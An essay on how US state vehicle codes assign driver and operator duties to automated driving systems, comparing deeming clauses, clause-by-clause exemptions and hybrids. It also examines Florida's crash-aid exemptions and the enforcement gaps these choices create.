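# Adapting human-centred statutes to autonomous vehicles and AI agents: clause-by-clause amendment or one definition of duties

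## How statutes assume a human, and the ways of changing them

Many statutes place duties on whoever drives, signs, pays, trades or speaks, and the legislators who wrote them assumed a human would do these things. A provision has a human premise if it works only when whoever acts has a body, a mind, a licence or a presence that only a human has. Software now drives taxis, places orders and makes telephone calls, so lawmakers have to decide what happens to these duties. They can amend each provision that has a human premise, or enact one rule that specifies who owes the duties when a machine acts. American states have been trying both approaches in their vehicle codes since the early 2010s, and their experience is the main evidence on how each goes wrong.

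Suppose an empty driverless taxi clips a parked car and breaks the car's mirror. Vehicle codes commonly require a driver in this position to stop, find the owner or leave a name, and call the police. Florida's rule, as summarised in the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2019), places all of these duties on "the driver". *Backseat Driving* (2012), a blog post by the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, lists who the driver of such a vehicle might be. It might be no one, a natural person (such as the owner, the occupant or whoever started the trip), a company (such as the fleet's owner, the service provider or the manufacturer) or, depending on the context, several of these at once. The taxi company could easily call the police, but the rule does not require it to do so unless it counts as the driver.

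### Driverless cars and AI agents

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels, which the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has adopted. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed and a Level 2 system with both, while the human does the rest. *Detailed Analysis of ADS-Deployment Readiness of the Existing Traffic Laws and Regulations* (Ma, Garrett and Morgan, 2020) explains that at Level 3 the human no longer has to drive actively while the system is on, but must take over when prompted. At Level 4 the human does not have to take over either. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere and in any conditions that a human driver could manage. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software of Levels 3 to 5, which can together perform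 the whole task of driving on a sustained basis. The taxi in the example is at Level 4, where most of the legal difficulty begins, because a Level 3 car still has a human in it who fits the wording of existing statutes.

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions with little human direction. Asked to book a hotel, for example, it might choose the site, fill in the form and pay. A developer builds the system, a deployer offers or runs it, and a user is the party it acts for. In a robotaxi service, the rough counterparts are the maker of the driving system, the fleet company and the passenger. The comparison is limited because an agent's degree of automation can change from one transaction to the next. Depending on the permissions its user has given, it may ask for approval before one purchase and complete the next alone.

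### The parts of a provision

A provision that imposes a duty specifies whom it binds, when it applies, what it requires, what state of mind is relevant, what sanction follows a breach, and how officials enforce it. Any of these parts can assume a human actor, and a legislature that amends one may leave the others unchanged.

Vehicle codes usually place duties on a "driver" or "operator". The National Academies' *Implications of Connected and Automated Driving Systems, Vol. 2* (2018), an audit of fifteen state codes, found that most build on the single rule that no person shall drive on a highway without a valid driver's licence. "Person" often includes firms and corporations, so that word alone does not require a human, but the licence does, because applicants supply a birth date, a photograph and a signature and take a vision test.

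A statute can also assume a human in the event that triggers a duty. Rules on unattended vehicles forbid a person in charge of a car to leave it standing without stopping the engine and taking the key. These rules are triggered by the absence of a human, so a driverless taxi waiting for its next passenger is arguably unattended all day. Other provisions assume a human in the act they require. When Smith read the codes of all the states in 2012, New York's required a driver to keep "at least one hand" on the steering mechanism whenever the vehicle was moving. Stanford CIS's *Are Autonomous Cars Even Legal?* describes this as basically the only rule of its kind that Smith found.

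State of mind is harder to define. Codes repeatedly tell drivers to be reasonable and prudent, and in the Daily Journal's *Self-driving vehicles in California*, Smith asked what "reasonable" means when applied to a computer. Reasonableness is strictly a standard of conduct, but it is judged by what a careful person would have noticed and decided. Offences that require knowledge or intent raise the same problem more sharply.

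A judge can suspend a driver's licence or send the driver to jail, but software has no licence and cannot be jailed. Fines are easier to adapt, and New York's code already allowed civil fines of up to $750 per offence against manufacturers that broke its equipment rules. Enforcement also assumes a human driver, since an ordinary traffic stop needs somebody behind the wheel to hand over the papers. The National Academies auditors added that an officer may not know whether a vehicle is automated, at what level, or whether the system was engaged at the time in question, a difficulty they expected to remain however the statutes were redrafted.

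### Why old words stop fitting

Earlier technologies raised the same kinds of legal problem that automated driving raises now. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) compared the law's troubles with railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation and genetic testing, and sorted them into four kinds. First, new conduct may need a special law, as when Congress required safety equipment on trains in 1893. Second, it may be uncertain how existing law applies, as it was with the word "mother" once one woman could supply the egg and another bear the child. Third, a rule may turn out too wide or too narrow for its purpose. A ban on vehicles in a park, meant to keep it quiet and safe, would cover a silent car that bounces harmlessly off people but not a noisy one that hovers overhead. Fourth, a rule may become obsolete because the facts behind it have changed. Some western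 legislatures protected open grazing by letting farmers sue over trampled crops only if they had built a proper fence. Once barbed wire made fencing cheap, the same statutes helped to close the range.

The driverless taxi raises all four problems. It is unclear whether the licensing sentence applies to it. The crash duty is too narrow if it covers only humans at the wheel. The requirement for a rear-view mirror is too broad, and will be obsolete if human driving ends. Nothing in an old code deals with the safety of driving software, which may need its own law.

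Bennett Moses doubts that better drafting can prevent such trouble, and gives the example of brakes. A statute that requires anti-lock brakes favours one device. Setting a maximum stopping distance instead would treat all brakes equally, but would still disadvantage a future car that protects people without stopping quickly. More general wording covers more inventions, but a duty as general as preserving human life is too vague to change how anyone builds a car. She wants agencies, courts and law reform bodies to keep adjusting the rules. It follows that neither many amendments nor one definition will be final, and that the ease of correcting a mistake matters as much as the quality of the first draft.

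### Fail open, fail closed and misdirected duty

A statute that still assumes a human actor can do three kinds of damage. A provision fails open when the activity stays lawful but nobody owes the duty. The National Academies audit shows how this could happen to most of a vehicle code. The usual licensing provision forbids a person to drive without a licence; it does not require every vehicle to have a licensed driver. If a court holds that "driving" means sitting at the controls, an empty car has no driver, and running it breaks no licensing rule. The rules of the road also apply to drivers, so on the same reading, if the car cuts across oncoming traffic, no driver has committed a violation. If it hits a parked car, nobody has to leave a name for the owner.

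A provision fails closed when the activity stays forbidden until someone changes or waives the rule. New York's one-hand rule is an example if read literally. So are inspection rules such as Ohio's, which require a sufficient brake pedal and could keep a car designed without pedals off the road. The auditors thought few of these equipment rules urgent, because most would cause problems only at Level 4 and above.

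A misdirected duty falls on a party who cannot perform it or did not control the conduct. Nevada's early law let the operator of a self-driving car send text messages but left the other duties of a driver in place. In Smith's example in the Daily Journal, a person who sends the car to park itself and gets drunk in a bar while it does so is drunk driving under that law.

Lawmakers tend to look for the closed failures first. The auditors themselves began by asking only whether state law was a barrier to automated vehicles. They widened the study when their reading showed that codes might also exempt these vehicles from duties that bind everyone else.

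### Amending each clause, defining once, or doing both

Clause-by-clause amendment means separately changing, exempting or reinterpreting each provision that assumes a human. The Reason Foundation's *Preparing your State Today for the Automated Vehicles of Tomorrow*, a policy brief from a free-market think tank, recommends explicit exemptions from overly prescriptive provisions, including requirements for mirrors, mufflers and windshields and the duties of a driver who strikes an unattended vehicle. The best argument for this approach is that similar provisions can protect different people. The National Academies auditors thought that a Level 4 car could do without mirrors, which serve only those inside it, but that pedestrians and cyclists would still benefit from its horn. A drafter has to read both rules to see that only the mirror requirement should be dropped. The exemption for striking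 an unattended vehicle needs the same care, because it removes the duty to leave a note for the owner, who may not be informed unless the drafter replaces that duty.

The National Academies team estimated that its audit covered well over 5,000 provisions, several hundred in each state, even after it had discarded a third to a half of every code in a first pass over section titles. Two lawyers coded eleven of the states and law students coded the other four. The team did not test whether different readers would flag the same provisions. It called human error inevitable at that scale, partly because legislatures sometimes put exceptions in strange places.

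A single definition is one rule, applied across a whole code or field, that names who owes the duties when a machine acts. It often takes the form of a deeming clause, which treats one thing as if it were another. Tennessee's clause treats an engaged ADS as the driver, the operator and even a "person". This approach is attractive because nearly everything else in a vehicle code depends on who is driving, so one sentence can attach hundreds of duties to a party, including duties in sections the drafters did not check. The National Academies' *Implications of Connected and Automated Driving Systems, Vol. 3* (2018) also found in interviews that public agencies and industry disagreed about which laws to change but agreed that clear definitions should come first, beginning with the role of the "operator".

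But redefining the driver changes only whom a provision binds. The required act, the state of mind and the sanction stay the same, and if the new driver is software, there may be nobody to sanction. If the definition names the wrong party, every duty of the driver also falls on that party.

The hybrid combines a single definition, specific amendments and a catch-all clause, which is a general instruction on how to read provisions the drafters did not list. A Georgia bill described in Robohub's *Georgia and Virginia legislation for automated driving and delivery robots* (2017) made the manufacturer of an automated vehicle its sole driver and also mapped a variety of existing provisions onto automated driving. The 2019 Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act is also a hybrid, since it is meant to clarify a state's vehicle code instead of replacing it, according to ATPRC's *Uniform Automated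 Operation of Vehicles Act Implications for Alabama* (2021). Michigan's bills, as quoted in Robohub's *Michigan's automated driving bills*, included a catch-all under which the system "shall be deemed to satisfy electronically all physical acts" required of a driver. The case for the hybrid is that each element covers a weakness of another: the definition reaches forgotten sections, the amendments change provisions that require acts a machine cannot perform, and the catch-all deals with whatever the audit missed. A catch-all can also produce the wrong result, since Michigan's, read literally, would treat the taxi as having left a note even if nobody had written one.

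### Leaving the old words to the courts

Legislators can also do nothing and let police, agencies and judges work out what the existing words mean. *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States* (Smith, 2014) gave this approach its strongest support. Smith had complained in a 2013 blog post of the same title about a newspaper column that declared driverless cars illegal in all fifty states. The 2014 article starts from the principle that everything is permitted unless prohibited, and looks for a prohibition in three places. The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic requires a driver who is at all times able to control the vehicle, which Smith thought a human able to intervene would probably satisfy. NHTSA's regulations contained no general obstacle, with the possible exception of a rule on emergency flashers. State vehicle codes probably did not prohibit automated driving either,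 though they might complicate it.

That argument shows that the taxi is probably allowed to make its trip, but not who must act after the crash. Smith expected that someone connected to the vehicle would need a licence and have to act prudently, but could not say in general who. Smith urged states to analyse their codes and offered draft language to those that wanted to clarify them. Eight years later, ATPRC's *Understanding AV Regulation* (2022) still listed crash duties, unattended vehicles and child seats among the questions likely to cause problems for states that had not legislated.

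Courts have sometimes adapted old rules well. The hearsay exception for business records assumed that the original entry came from someone's first-hand observation, and according to Bennett Moses, many judges altered it to admit computer printouts. Her other examples are less encouraging. The Illinois Supreme Court treated a railway line as a public thoroughfare in one case about injured animals and decided the opposite in a later one, and the railway won both cases. In a Tennessee divorce over frozen embryos, three successive courts each gave a different answer.

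Whether driverless cars are legal may depend on local sympathies. Smith says in Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who’s at the Wheel?* that it comes down to "interpretation or enforcement discretion", and communities will read existing law as supporting the technology or not, depending on whether they welcome it. Judges would also be relying on precedents made for other purposes. In at least two states they have held that a person asleep behind the wheel of an idling car is operating it, which is a sensible way to reach drunk drivers. If they applied the same reading to a passenger dozing in the front seat of a Level 4 car, they would put every duty of a driver on someone who was never driving.

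## Who counts as the driver: state definitions compared

Most legislatures that want driverless cars on their roads have enacted deeming clauses, which define who counts as the driver rather than leaving the question to judges. *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), a table from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), listed 28 states in July 2026 that allow at least some deployment of automated vehicles, eight that allow only testing and fourteen with no specific rules. Depending on the state, the operator of a car that drives itself may be the person who started the trip, the owner or the driving system. Some clauses treat that party as the operator only for certain purposes, and a few direct traffic tickets to someone else.

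### Florida: from the person who starts the car to the system

The Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016), a section dating from 2012, defined the operator as the person who caused the vehicle's autonomous technology to engage, whether or not that person was in the vehicle. It also allowed anyone with a valid driving licence to operate such a vehicle on the state's roads.

This definition changes little for an owner who presses a button and rides along, because a licensed human still owes the duties and can still pay the fines. It fits a taxi fleet badly. An employee who switches on forty cars in the morning becomes the operator of all forty and owes a driver's duties for all of them at once, possibly with no means of steering any of them. If passengers start their own trips from a screen, each passenger is the operator, including those who have no licence or have been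 drinking. The definition then puts the duties on the wrong person, as Nevada's early law did.

In 2019 the legislature changed the operator from the person to the system. Under the Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), the engaged automated driving system "shall be deemed to be the operator", as before whether or not anyone is in the vehicle. The legislature kept the old clause's limiting words, "for purposes of this chapter" and "unless the context otherwise requires". Unless another statute provides otherwise, courts may not interpret traffic or motor vehicle laws to prevent the system from being the operator, or to require a licensed human operator for a fully autonomous vehicle.

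The fleet employee and the passenger no longer owe a driver's duties, but the section does not name a person or company to take on those duties or even to receive a ticket.

### Texas: from the owner to the system, with the owner taking the ticket

Texas arrived at the same operator after first choosing a different one. A House bill, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3475* (2017), would have made the engaged system the operator for assessing compliance with traffic laws and treated it as licensed. Legislators instead passed a Senate bill that, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2017), made the system's owner the operator "solely" for assessing compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws, while treating the system itself as licensed.

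A court could enforce this clause because an owner can be identified and located and usually has some money. It was harder to tell who the owner was, because the clause referred to the owner of the driving system, and a buyer may own a car outright while the manufacturer keeps the rights in the software. The sponsor seems to have wanted to cover manufacturers, since the statement of intent at the head of the analysis also describes the makers of the vehicle and of the system as owners. The enacted text contained no such statement and took its definition of an owner from another chapter of the code.

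The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) separated the operator from the party held responsible for violations. The automated driving system, when engaged, is now the operator, "including for purposes of assessing compliance". Police issue any citation to the vehicle's owner or, if a company runs the car under a state authorization, to the authorization holder. Only businesses that carry passengers or goods without a human driver need an authorization, so a citation for a private car goes to its owner. Because the act refers to the vehicle's owner, ownership of the software no longer matters.

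The redrafting opened a gap at Level 3. The 2017 act defined an ADS as a system that could handle its own failures without human help, which excluded Level 3 cars. The Senate analysts reasoned that most existing law already applied to those cars because a person was at the wheel. The 2025 act counts Level 3 systems as ADSs, and so as operators. But its citation clause applies only to an "automated motor vehicle", which the act defines as Level 4 or 5. If a Level 3 car speeds while its system is on, the system is the operator, but the act does not specify whom to cite. The person in the driving seat can argue that the system was operating the car.

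The act also uses the verb "operate" in a way that does not match its use of "operator". It makes the system the operator, then makes it an offence for a person to "operate" an automated vehicle commercially without a human driver or an authorization. A company charged with this offence could argue that the system had operated the vehicle. A court would probably reject this argument, because otherwise almost nobody could commit the offence. Tennessee's act has the same mismatch, since its exemption from licensing covers "a person operating" a vehicle whose system is engaged. Utah uses a separate verb, "dispatch", when a company puts a driverless car into service.

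### Georgia and North Carolina keep a human or a company

Georgia's *Senate Bill 219* (Georgia General Assembly, 2017) would have made the manufacturer the sole driver, but it did not pass in that form. As introduced, it changed the definitions of both "driver" and "operator". An amendment recorded as adopted revised only the definition of "operator", extending it to any person who causes an automated vehicle to move with its system engaged. The legislature passed a version that follows that amendment, so Georgia has roughly the definition that Florida gave up two years later.

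Nobody replaced the lost change to the definition of "driver", so in the Georgia Code (2020) the word still meant a person who drives or has actual physical control of the vehicle. Georgia addressed important duties to drivers. When the bill came before the legislature, the general rule of careful driving began "A driver shall exercise due care". In Georgia, the operator of an empty car is whoever sent it off, but on the ordinary reading the car has no driver, so the duty of due care in that section applies to nobody. The act dealt with crash duties separately, which narrows the gap.

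Georgia's wording also leaves open who "causes" a robotaxi to move. The passenger who orders it, the employee who puts it into service and the company that runs it could each qualify. Utah's definition of dispatch reflects this difficulty by allowing for several agents who each perform part of the job.

North Carolina hardly defines the operator. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Regulation of Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), an operator is a "person", but not an occupant who only chooses destinations or schedules trips. The legislature did not specify who the operator is instead. It could leave this out because it made the person in whose name the vehicle is registered responsible for moving violations, a rule that a court can enforce without deciding who was driving.

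### Arizona, Tennessee and Utah name the system

The Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles* makes the engaged system the driver or operator for assessing compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws. Before a fully autonomous vehicle may run without a human driver, somebody must file a written statement with the transportation department, acknowledging that the state may ticket or otherwise penalise them if the vehicle breaks the law. The state then has a named party who has accepted this role in advance, somewhat as the automated-driving provider does under the 2019 Uniform Act. The filing rule does not apply when a licensed human in the car is able to take over. The system is still the driver on those trips, but there may be no statement on file and therefore nobody who has agreed to accept the penalties.

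Tennessee went furthest in treating software as a legal actor. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 151* (2017) added an engaged automated driving system (ADS) to the definition of a "person", alongside firms and corporations, and made it the driver and operator "when the context requires". The drafters then had to write "human person" in the sections on child seats to make clear that a parent or companion, not the system, must buckle the child in. A separate clause also makes the system the driver for purposes of liability for traffic violations and the owner's or lessee's liability for injuries, but only if it is "operated reasonably" and according to the manufacturer's instructions and warnings. The act remains in the Tennessee Code as chapter 30 of the motor vehicle title (*Automated Vehicles Act*, 2025).

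Utah also allows the system to be the operator but does not make it a person. The Utah Legislature's *Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2019) defines an operator as a human driver or an ADS that operates a vehicle. The same bill expanded the definition of "person" to include trusts, joint ventures and any other legal or commercial entity, but did not list software. Another section makes the ADS "responsible for the compliant operation of the vehicle". If a Level 3 system issues a takeover request to a human, it remains responsible until it disengages. A Level 4 or 5 system remains responsible until a human begins to operate the vehicle.

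The Utah Legislature's *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (2026), a bill effective 6 May 2026, kept the automated driving system (ADS) as the operator. The 2019 text had stated separately that the ADS is responsible for vehicles designed to run only on an ADS, and the bill made a small correction by extending this to any equipped vehicle whose ADS is engaged. The larger change lets an injured person sue the registered owner, or whoever dispatched the car, without proving fault, but caps recovery by this route at $100,000. The legislature scheduled the new liability rules for repeal in July 2030.

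| State and year | Operator while the system drives | For what purposes | Who receives the citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, before 2019 | Person who engages the system | The traffic chapter, "unless the context otherwise requires" | No separate rule; the operator is a person |
| Florida, 2019 | The system | The same | Nobody named in the section |
| Texas, 2017 | Owner of the system | "Solely" for assessing compliance | No separate rule; the operator is the owner |
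| Texas, 2025 | The system | No stated limit, "including" assessing compliance | Vehicle owner or authorization holder, at Levels 4 and 5 |
| Georgia, 2017 | Person who causes the vehicle to move | The motor vehicle title, but only where it uses "operator" | No separate rule; the operator is a person |
| North Carolina, 2017 | A "person", not identified | The article on fully autonomous vehicles | Registered owner, for moving violations |
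| Arizona, 2021 | The system | Assessing compliance | Person who filed the written statement |
| Tennessee, 2017 | The system, which is also a "person" | "When the context requires", with a conditional clause on liability | Nobody else named |
| Utah, 2019 and 2026 | The system, which is not a "person" | The traffic code generally, and assessing compliance | Nobody else named |

### An operator with no money and no address

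Legislators have good reason to name the system as the driver. The system steers, so an officer or judge can apply the rules of the road to its movements without treating a sleeping passenger as the one who made the turn. The clause also protects people, such as the fleet employee in Florida, who would otherwise take on a driver's duties by accident.

Driving software owns nothing, so it cannot pay a fine for a violation. A court also cannot easily begin a case against it. Someone must first deliver the papers to a person, an office or a registered agent, and software has none of these unless a statute supplies one. A summons left in the car might reach only a passenger with no connection to the violation.

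Penalty provisions commonly apply to a "person" who violates a section, as Utah's licensing law does. In Utah, an ADS can be an operator but not a person, so it may owe a duty but fall outside the provision that punishes a breach. Tennessee avoids this gap by defining "person" to include an ADS. A Tennessee court could hold that an ADS is a person who ran a red light, but it would still have no way to collect the fine.

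In both states the prosecutor would look for a human or a company behind the system, and the deeming clause makes that harder. Before the clause, the prosecutor could argue that the owner or the fleet company was the driver. Now the defendant can reply that the legislature assigned that role to the software. A clause that names only the system therefore tends to leave no one liable.

Some sanctions do work against a machine. Utah's motor vehicle division may revoke a vehicle's registration if the transportation or public safety department finds that the vehicle's system drives unsafely. Texas can suspend or restrict an authorization, but private owners do not need one. Taking a car off the road prevents further violations better than a fine would, but it is a severe penalty for one illegal turn.

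Texas, Arizona and North Carolina have dealt with the problem by specifying who receives the traffic citation. These clauses are easy to write and do not require the legislature to decide who was really driving. But a rule that the owner receives any citation does not make the owner responsible for an operator's other duties. The legislature must assign each of those duties separately, or it stays with the software.

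### "Solely", "this chapter" and "context"

The limiting words in a deeming clause determine how far it extends, and small changes to them can matter as much as the choice of operator. The Texas clause of 2017, for example, included the word "solely". If an automated car had run a red light and injured a cyclist, the owner of the automated driving system would have been the operator for the purposes of the ticket. Because of "solely", however, the cyclist could not have used the clause in a lawsuit to show that the owner had been driving carelessly. The cyclist would have needed some other ground, such as a defect in the car or poor maintenance.

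The 2025 act replaced "solely" with "including", which appears to make the system the operator for every purpose. Although "solely" had limited a burden on owners, removing it probably helps them, because the software is now the operator and an owner whom the cyclist sues as the driver can cite the statute in defence.

Florida's clause applies only "for purposes of this chapter", meaning the traffic chapter. Elsewhere in the code, "operator" keeps its old meaning, so the legislature had to deal with licensing in a separate sentence that overrides "any other law". The rule against reading other motor vehicle laws to exclude the system as operator reaches beyond the chapter, but it does not make the system the operator under those laws. North Carolina's definition is narrower still, since it governs only the article on fully autonomous vehicles and the ordinary rules of the road are in other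 articles.

Arizona's clause and one of Utah's make the system the operator for "assessing compliance" with traffic and motor vehicle laws. This wording plainly covers whether a turn was illegal. It fits less well where the law requires an operator to do something, such as report a crash. A court could hold that failing to report is also a failure to comply, or that the clause is for judging driving and does not transfer duties to act.

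The phrase "unless the context otherwise requires" lets judges set the clause aside when applying it would produce an absurd result. Software can exceed a speed limit, so applying the clause there raises no problem. But if a provision requires the operator to pay a penalty, a Florida judge could decide that the context requires an operator able to pay, and refuse to treat the system as one. The clause doesn't specify who would be the operator instead. The judge would have to return to the ordinary definition of an operator, which assumes a human, or choose the owner without clear authority to do so. Courts usually read penal statutes narrowly, and a defendant would object that the judge was creating an offence.

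Florida treats the system as the operator unless the context indicates otherwise. Tennessee reversed that presumption and treats the system as the driver only "when the context requires". A litigant in Tennessee therefore has to show that a given provision requires treating the system as the driver. If the court disagrees, the definition does not identify another driver for an ADS-operated vehicle.

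### Side effects for human drivers

The definitions in a vehicle code also apply to people who have never used an automated car, and two of these acts seem to have unsettled the law for them. Tennessee defines the driver of a "conventionally operated vehicle" as the person in control, and the driver of an "ADS-operated vehicle" as the engaged system. But it defines an ADS-operated vehicle as one equipped with an ADS. If someone switches the system off and steers by hand, the car is still an ADS-operated vehicle, and on a literal reading it has no driver because the system is not engaged. The act does not define "conventionally operated vehicle", so a court can avoid this result by treating the car as one while the person steers.

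Utah made a more serious drafting error. Its 2019 act defined a "human driver" as a natural person with a valid licence who performs some or all of the driving. The act also replaced "person" with "human driver" in the licensing rule, so that a human driver may not drive without a licence. Read literally, the rule applies only to people who already have a licence. An unlicensed teenager at the wheel is not a human driver and so does not break the rule. Nor is the teenager an operator under the traffic code, because that definition depends on the same term. No sensible judge would accept this reading, but a prosecutor should not have to argue against it. The legislature has apparently noticed the problem, since several neighbouring definitions in the version that the 2026 bill amended refer to a human driver "with a valid driver license", which would be redundant if the main definition still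 included the licence.

The 2026 bill may have introduced a new problem by narrowing the definition of an ADS to systems that conform to all applicable federal vehicle safety standards in force when the vehicle was made. Federal regulators can exempt a car from standards written for human controls. The nearby definition of a vehicle designed only for driverless use allows for such exemptions, but the definition of an ADS does not. If a court decided that an exempted standard was still "applicable", the car's software would not be an ADS under Utah law and so could not be its operator. The more natural reading is that a standard does not apply to a car exempted from it, but repeating the exemption in the ADS definition would have removed the doubt.

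### One car in seven states

Suppose a mother in North Carolina owns a Level 4 car registered in her name. She stays at home while her adult daughter borrows it, enters a destination in Utah, presses start and sits in the back seat. The manufacturer built both the car and its driving system, and keeps the rights to the software. The car takes a roundabout route and makes one illegal left turn in each of the seven states in the table.

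In North Carolina, the daughter is not the operator if choosing the destination and starting the trip count as purely strategic functions. The statute does not identify anyone else as the operator, but the mother, as the registered owner, is responsible for the turn.

In Tennessee, the system is the operator. If the daughter had dismissed a warning to clean a sensor, the clause on traffic liability might no longer protect the humans, because it requires them to comply with the manufacturer's warnings. Under the general definition, the system would still be the operator if the context required it. The two provisions could therefore lead to different conclusions about the same turn.

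When the car crosses from Tennessee into Georgia, the daughter becomes its operator, although she has done nothing new. Georgia's definition of an operator includes a person who causes a car to travel with its automated driving system engaged. She is still not the driver there, because she does not have physical control of the car. An officer would need to check whether the rule on left turns says "operator" or "driver" to know if it applies to her.

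When the car crosses into Florida, the system becomes the operator again, and the section does not name a person to receive a traffic ticket. If they had made this trip in 2018, Florida would have treated the daughter as the operator.

The car then drives along the Gulf coast to Texas. The driving system is the operator there too, but the mother receives the citation as the car's owner, because a private trip needs no authorization. In 2018 she would have received it only if she counted as the owner of the driving system, and she might have argued that the manufacturer was the system's owner.

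In Arizona the system is the driver. Because the daughter is in the back seat and cannot take over, the car may be on the road only if somebody has filed the written statement. If the manufacturer filed it, the manufacturer can receive the ticket. If nobody did, the trip is unlawful and the department may order the car off the road, even though the same trip was lawful in Texas the day before.

In Utah the operator is the system, which is responsible for the turn but is not a person the state can fine. If the turn also damages another car, that car's owner can sue the mother under the 2026 rules. The owner might also be able to sue the daughter, if pressing start counts as dispatching the vehicle.

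The manufacturer's software chose every one of these turns, but only Arizona's clause gives the state a clear way to ticket the manufacturer, and only if the manufacturer volunteered. If the daughter rides on into Wyoming, one of the fourteen states without specific rules, a court would have to decide from the ordinary vehicle code whether the car has a driver.

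## Duties that need a human body: crash aid, unattended vehicles and screens

Designating a legal operator does not help much when a duty requires hands, eyes or a voice. A driving system can keep to a speed limit, but it cannot carry an injured cyclist, leave a note on a windscreen or take a key out of an ignition. Florida's legislators exempted driverless cars from most duties of this kind. Other states have assigned them to the owner, treated the machine as having performed them, or told courts to disregard rules that make sense only for a human.

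### Florida's section-by-section exemptions

The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/HB 311* (2019) made the driving system the operator. Strictly speaking, the bill is a hybrid, because it also contains a small catch-all clause disapplying any ride-hailing rule that "reasonably applies only to a human driver". But for duties that need a body, it proceeds clause by clause, amending six sections of the traffic chapter and adding one to the licensing chapter. The governor approved the act in June 2019 and it took effect on 1 July, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *House of Representatives Staff Analysis* (2019).

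| Provision | Ordinary duty | Likely purpose | When the exemption applies | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316.062, information and aid | Driver gives name, address and registration number, and helps the injured | Medical help, and somebody to claim against | Fully autonomous vehicle, if the owner reports the crash or the vehicle can alert police | No duty to the injured person under this section |
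| 316.063, unattended property | Driver stops, finds the owner, leaves details and notifies police | Owner learns who did the damage | Same | No duty to the property's owner under this section |
| 316.065(1), crash notice | Driver notifies police of injury, death or damage apparently above $500 | Prompt investigation | Same | The section's other subsections |
| 316.1975, unattended vehicles | Person in charge stops the engine, locks the ignition and takes the key; on a slope, also sets the brake and turns the wheels | Preventing theft and runaway cars | Fully autonomous vehicle with the system engaged | The full rule once the system is off |
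| 316.303, screens | No television or video visible from the driver's seat in a moving car | Attention to the road | Any vehicle with the system engaged | The ban while a human drives |
| 316.305, texting | No texting, emailing or instant messaging while operating | Attention to the road | Operator of an autonomous vehicle with the system engaged | The ban while a human drives |
| Chapter 322, licensing | Driver holds a licence | Competence and identification | Fully autonomous vehicle with the system engaged and no human operator | Nothing in the chapter for such trips |

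### What an injured person loses

Florida's duty to give aid after a crash can largely be met without a person at the scene. Under the Florida Statutes' *Duty to give information and render aid* (2024), a driver must give reasonable assistance, which includes carrying an injured person to a doctor or hospital or "the making of arrangements" for someone else to do so. An employee in a control room can call an ambulance and read out the owner's name and the registration number through the car's speaker. A driver must also show a licence on request, but only "if available". The legislature could therefore have required the fleet company to do nearly everything the section requires of a driver.

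Instead it disapplied the whole section if the owner, or somebody acting for the owner, promptly reports the crash to the police, or if the vehicle "has the capability of alerting" them. The first condition gives the owner a reason to call, so it partly serves the purpose of a duty. The second depends only on the car's equipment, so a car with a suitable connection could qualify even if neither the car nor any person contacts the police. A court could hold that a car whose antenna broke in the crash no longer has the capability, but that reading would not exclude an intact car that fails to call.

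Suppose such a car knocks down a cyclist on an empty road. A human driver would have to help and, if the cyclist were unconscious and no officer was present, report the crash to the police. Under the exemption, this section requires nobody to do either. The same condition also removes the separate duty to notify the police. A fleet company would probably call for help anyway, if only to protect its reputation, but the cyclist could not insist on it.

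The cyclist still has some protection, but only if the police learn of the crash. Under the Florida Statutes' *Written reports of crashes*, an officer who investigates an injury crash must file a report within ten days of finishing the investigation. The report must describe the vehicles, which should help the cyclist trace the owner, but it does not replace help at the roadside.

The legislature also left the more serious crash offence unchanged. Breaking the aid section, 316.062, is only a noncriminal infraction, but the Florida Statutes' *Crash involving death or personal injuries* (2025) makes it a felony for a driver to wilfully leave the scene of an injury crash. The driver must stop and stay until "he or she has fulfilled the requirements of s. 316.062". If that section does not apply, there are no requirements to fulfil, so on one reading the car may leave as soon as it has stopped.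 A judge who found that absurd could require it to wait for the police, but the text does not require this.

An empty car may have no driver to commit the offence. The Florida Senate analysts quote the code's definition of a driver as a person who drives or has actual physical control of a vehicle, and the 2019 act made the system only the "operator". A court must normally order a driver who breaks the felony section to pay restitution to the victim. Without a driver, there is nobody to order, so the cyclist could lose that money and would have to sue instead.

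The licensing exemption applies only "without a human operator", but the crash exemptions have no such limit, so they apply even when the owner is riding in the back seat and could get out to help. The act also extends them to cars with an engaged teleoperation system, which lets a remote person supervise or do the driving. That person must be in the United States and hold a driving licence, and may be watching the crash on a camera. If the remote person is doing all the driving, the crash exemptions may not apply, because they still require the automated driving system to be engaged.

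There is a reasonable case for some exemption, because a duty that only somebody at the scene could perform would put every driverless fleet in breach after its first crash and might keep the cars off the road. But that argument supports excusing only the acts that a distant company cannot perform, such as lifting the cyclist, and not the telephone call.

### Parking, screens and texting

The public loses much less from the parking exemption. A driving system that is switched on can hold the brakes, so even without performing the action the old rule required, it prevents the runaway car that the rule was probably meant to stop. The same act requires a fully autonomous vehicle to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a complete stop with hazard lamps on, if its system fails.

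The screen exemptions are harder to judge because they apply at lower levels of automation. They allow video and texting in any vehicle with an engaged automated driving system, including Level 3, whereas the crash and parking exemptions cover only vehicles designed to work without a human operator. A person who may have to take over at short notice can therefore watch a film in the driver's seat. Florida had permitted this in some form since 2016, and the 2019 act mainly updated the terminology. As a safeguard, a car of this kind that detects a system failure must alert the human and then either require the human to take control or bring itself to a safe state. The safeguard depends on how fast somebody absorbed in a film can respond, and the section sets no minimum warning time.

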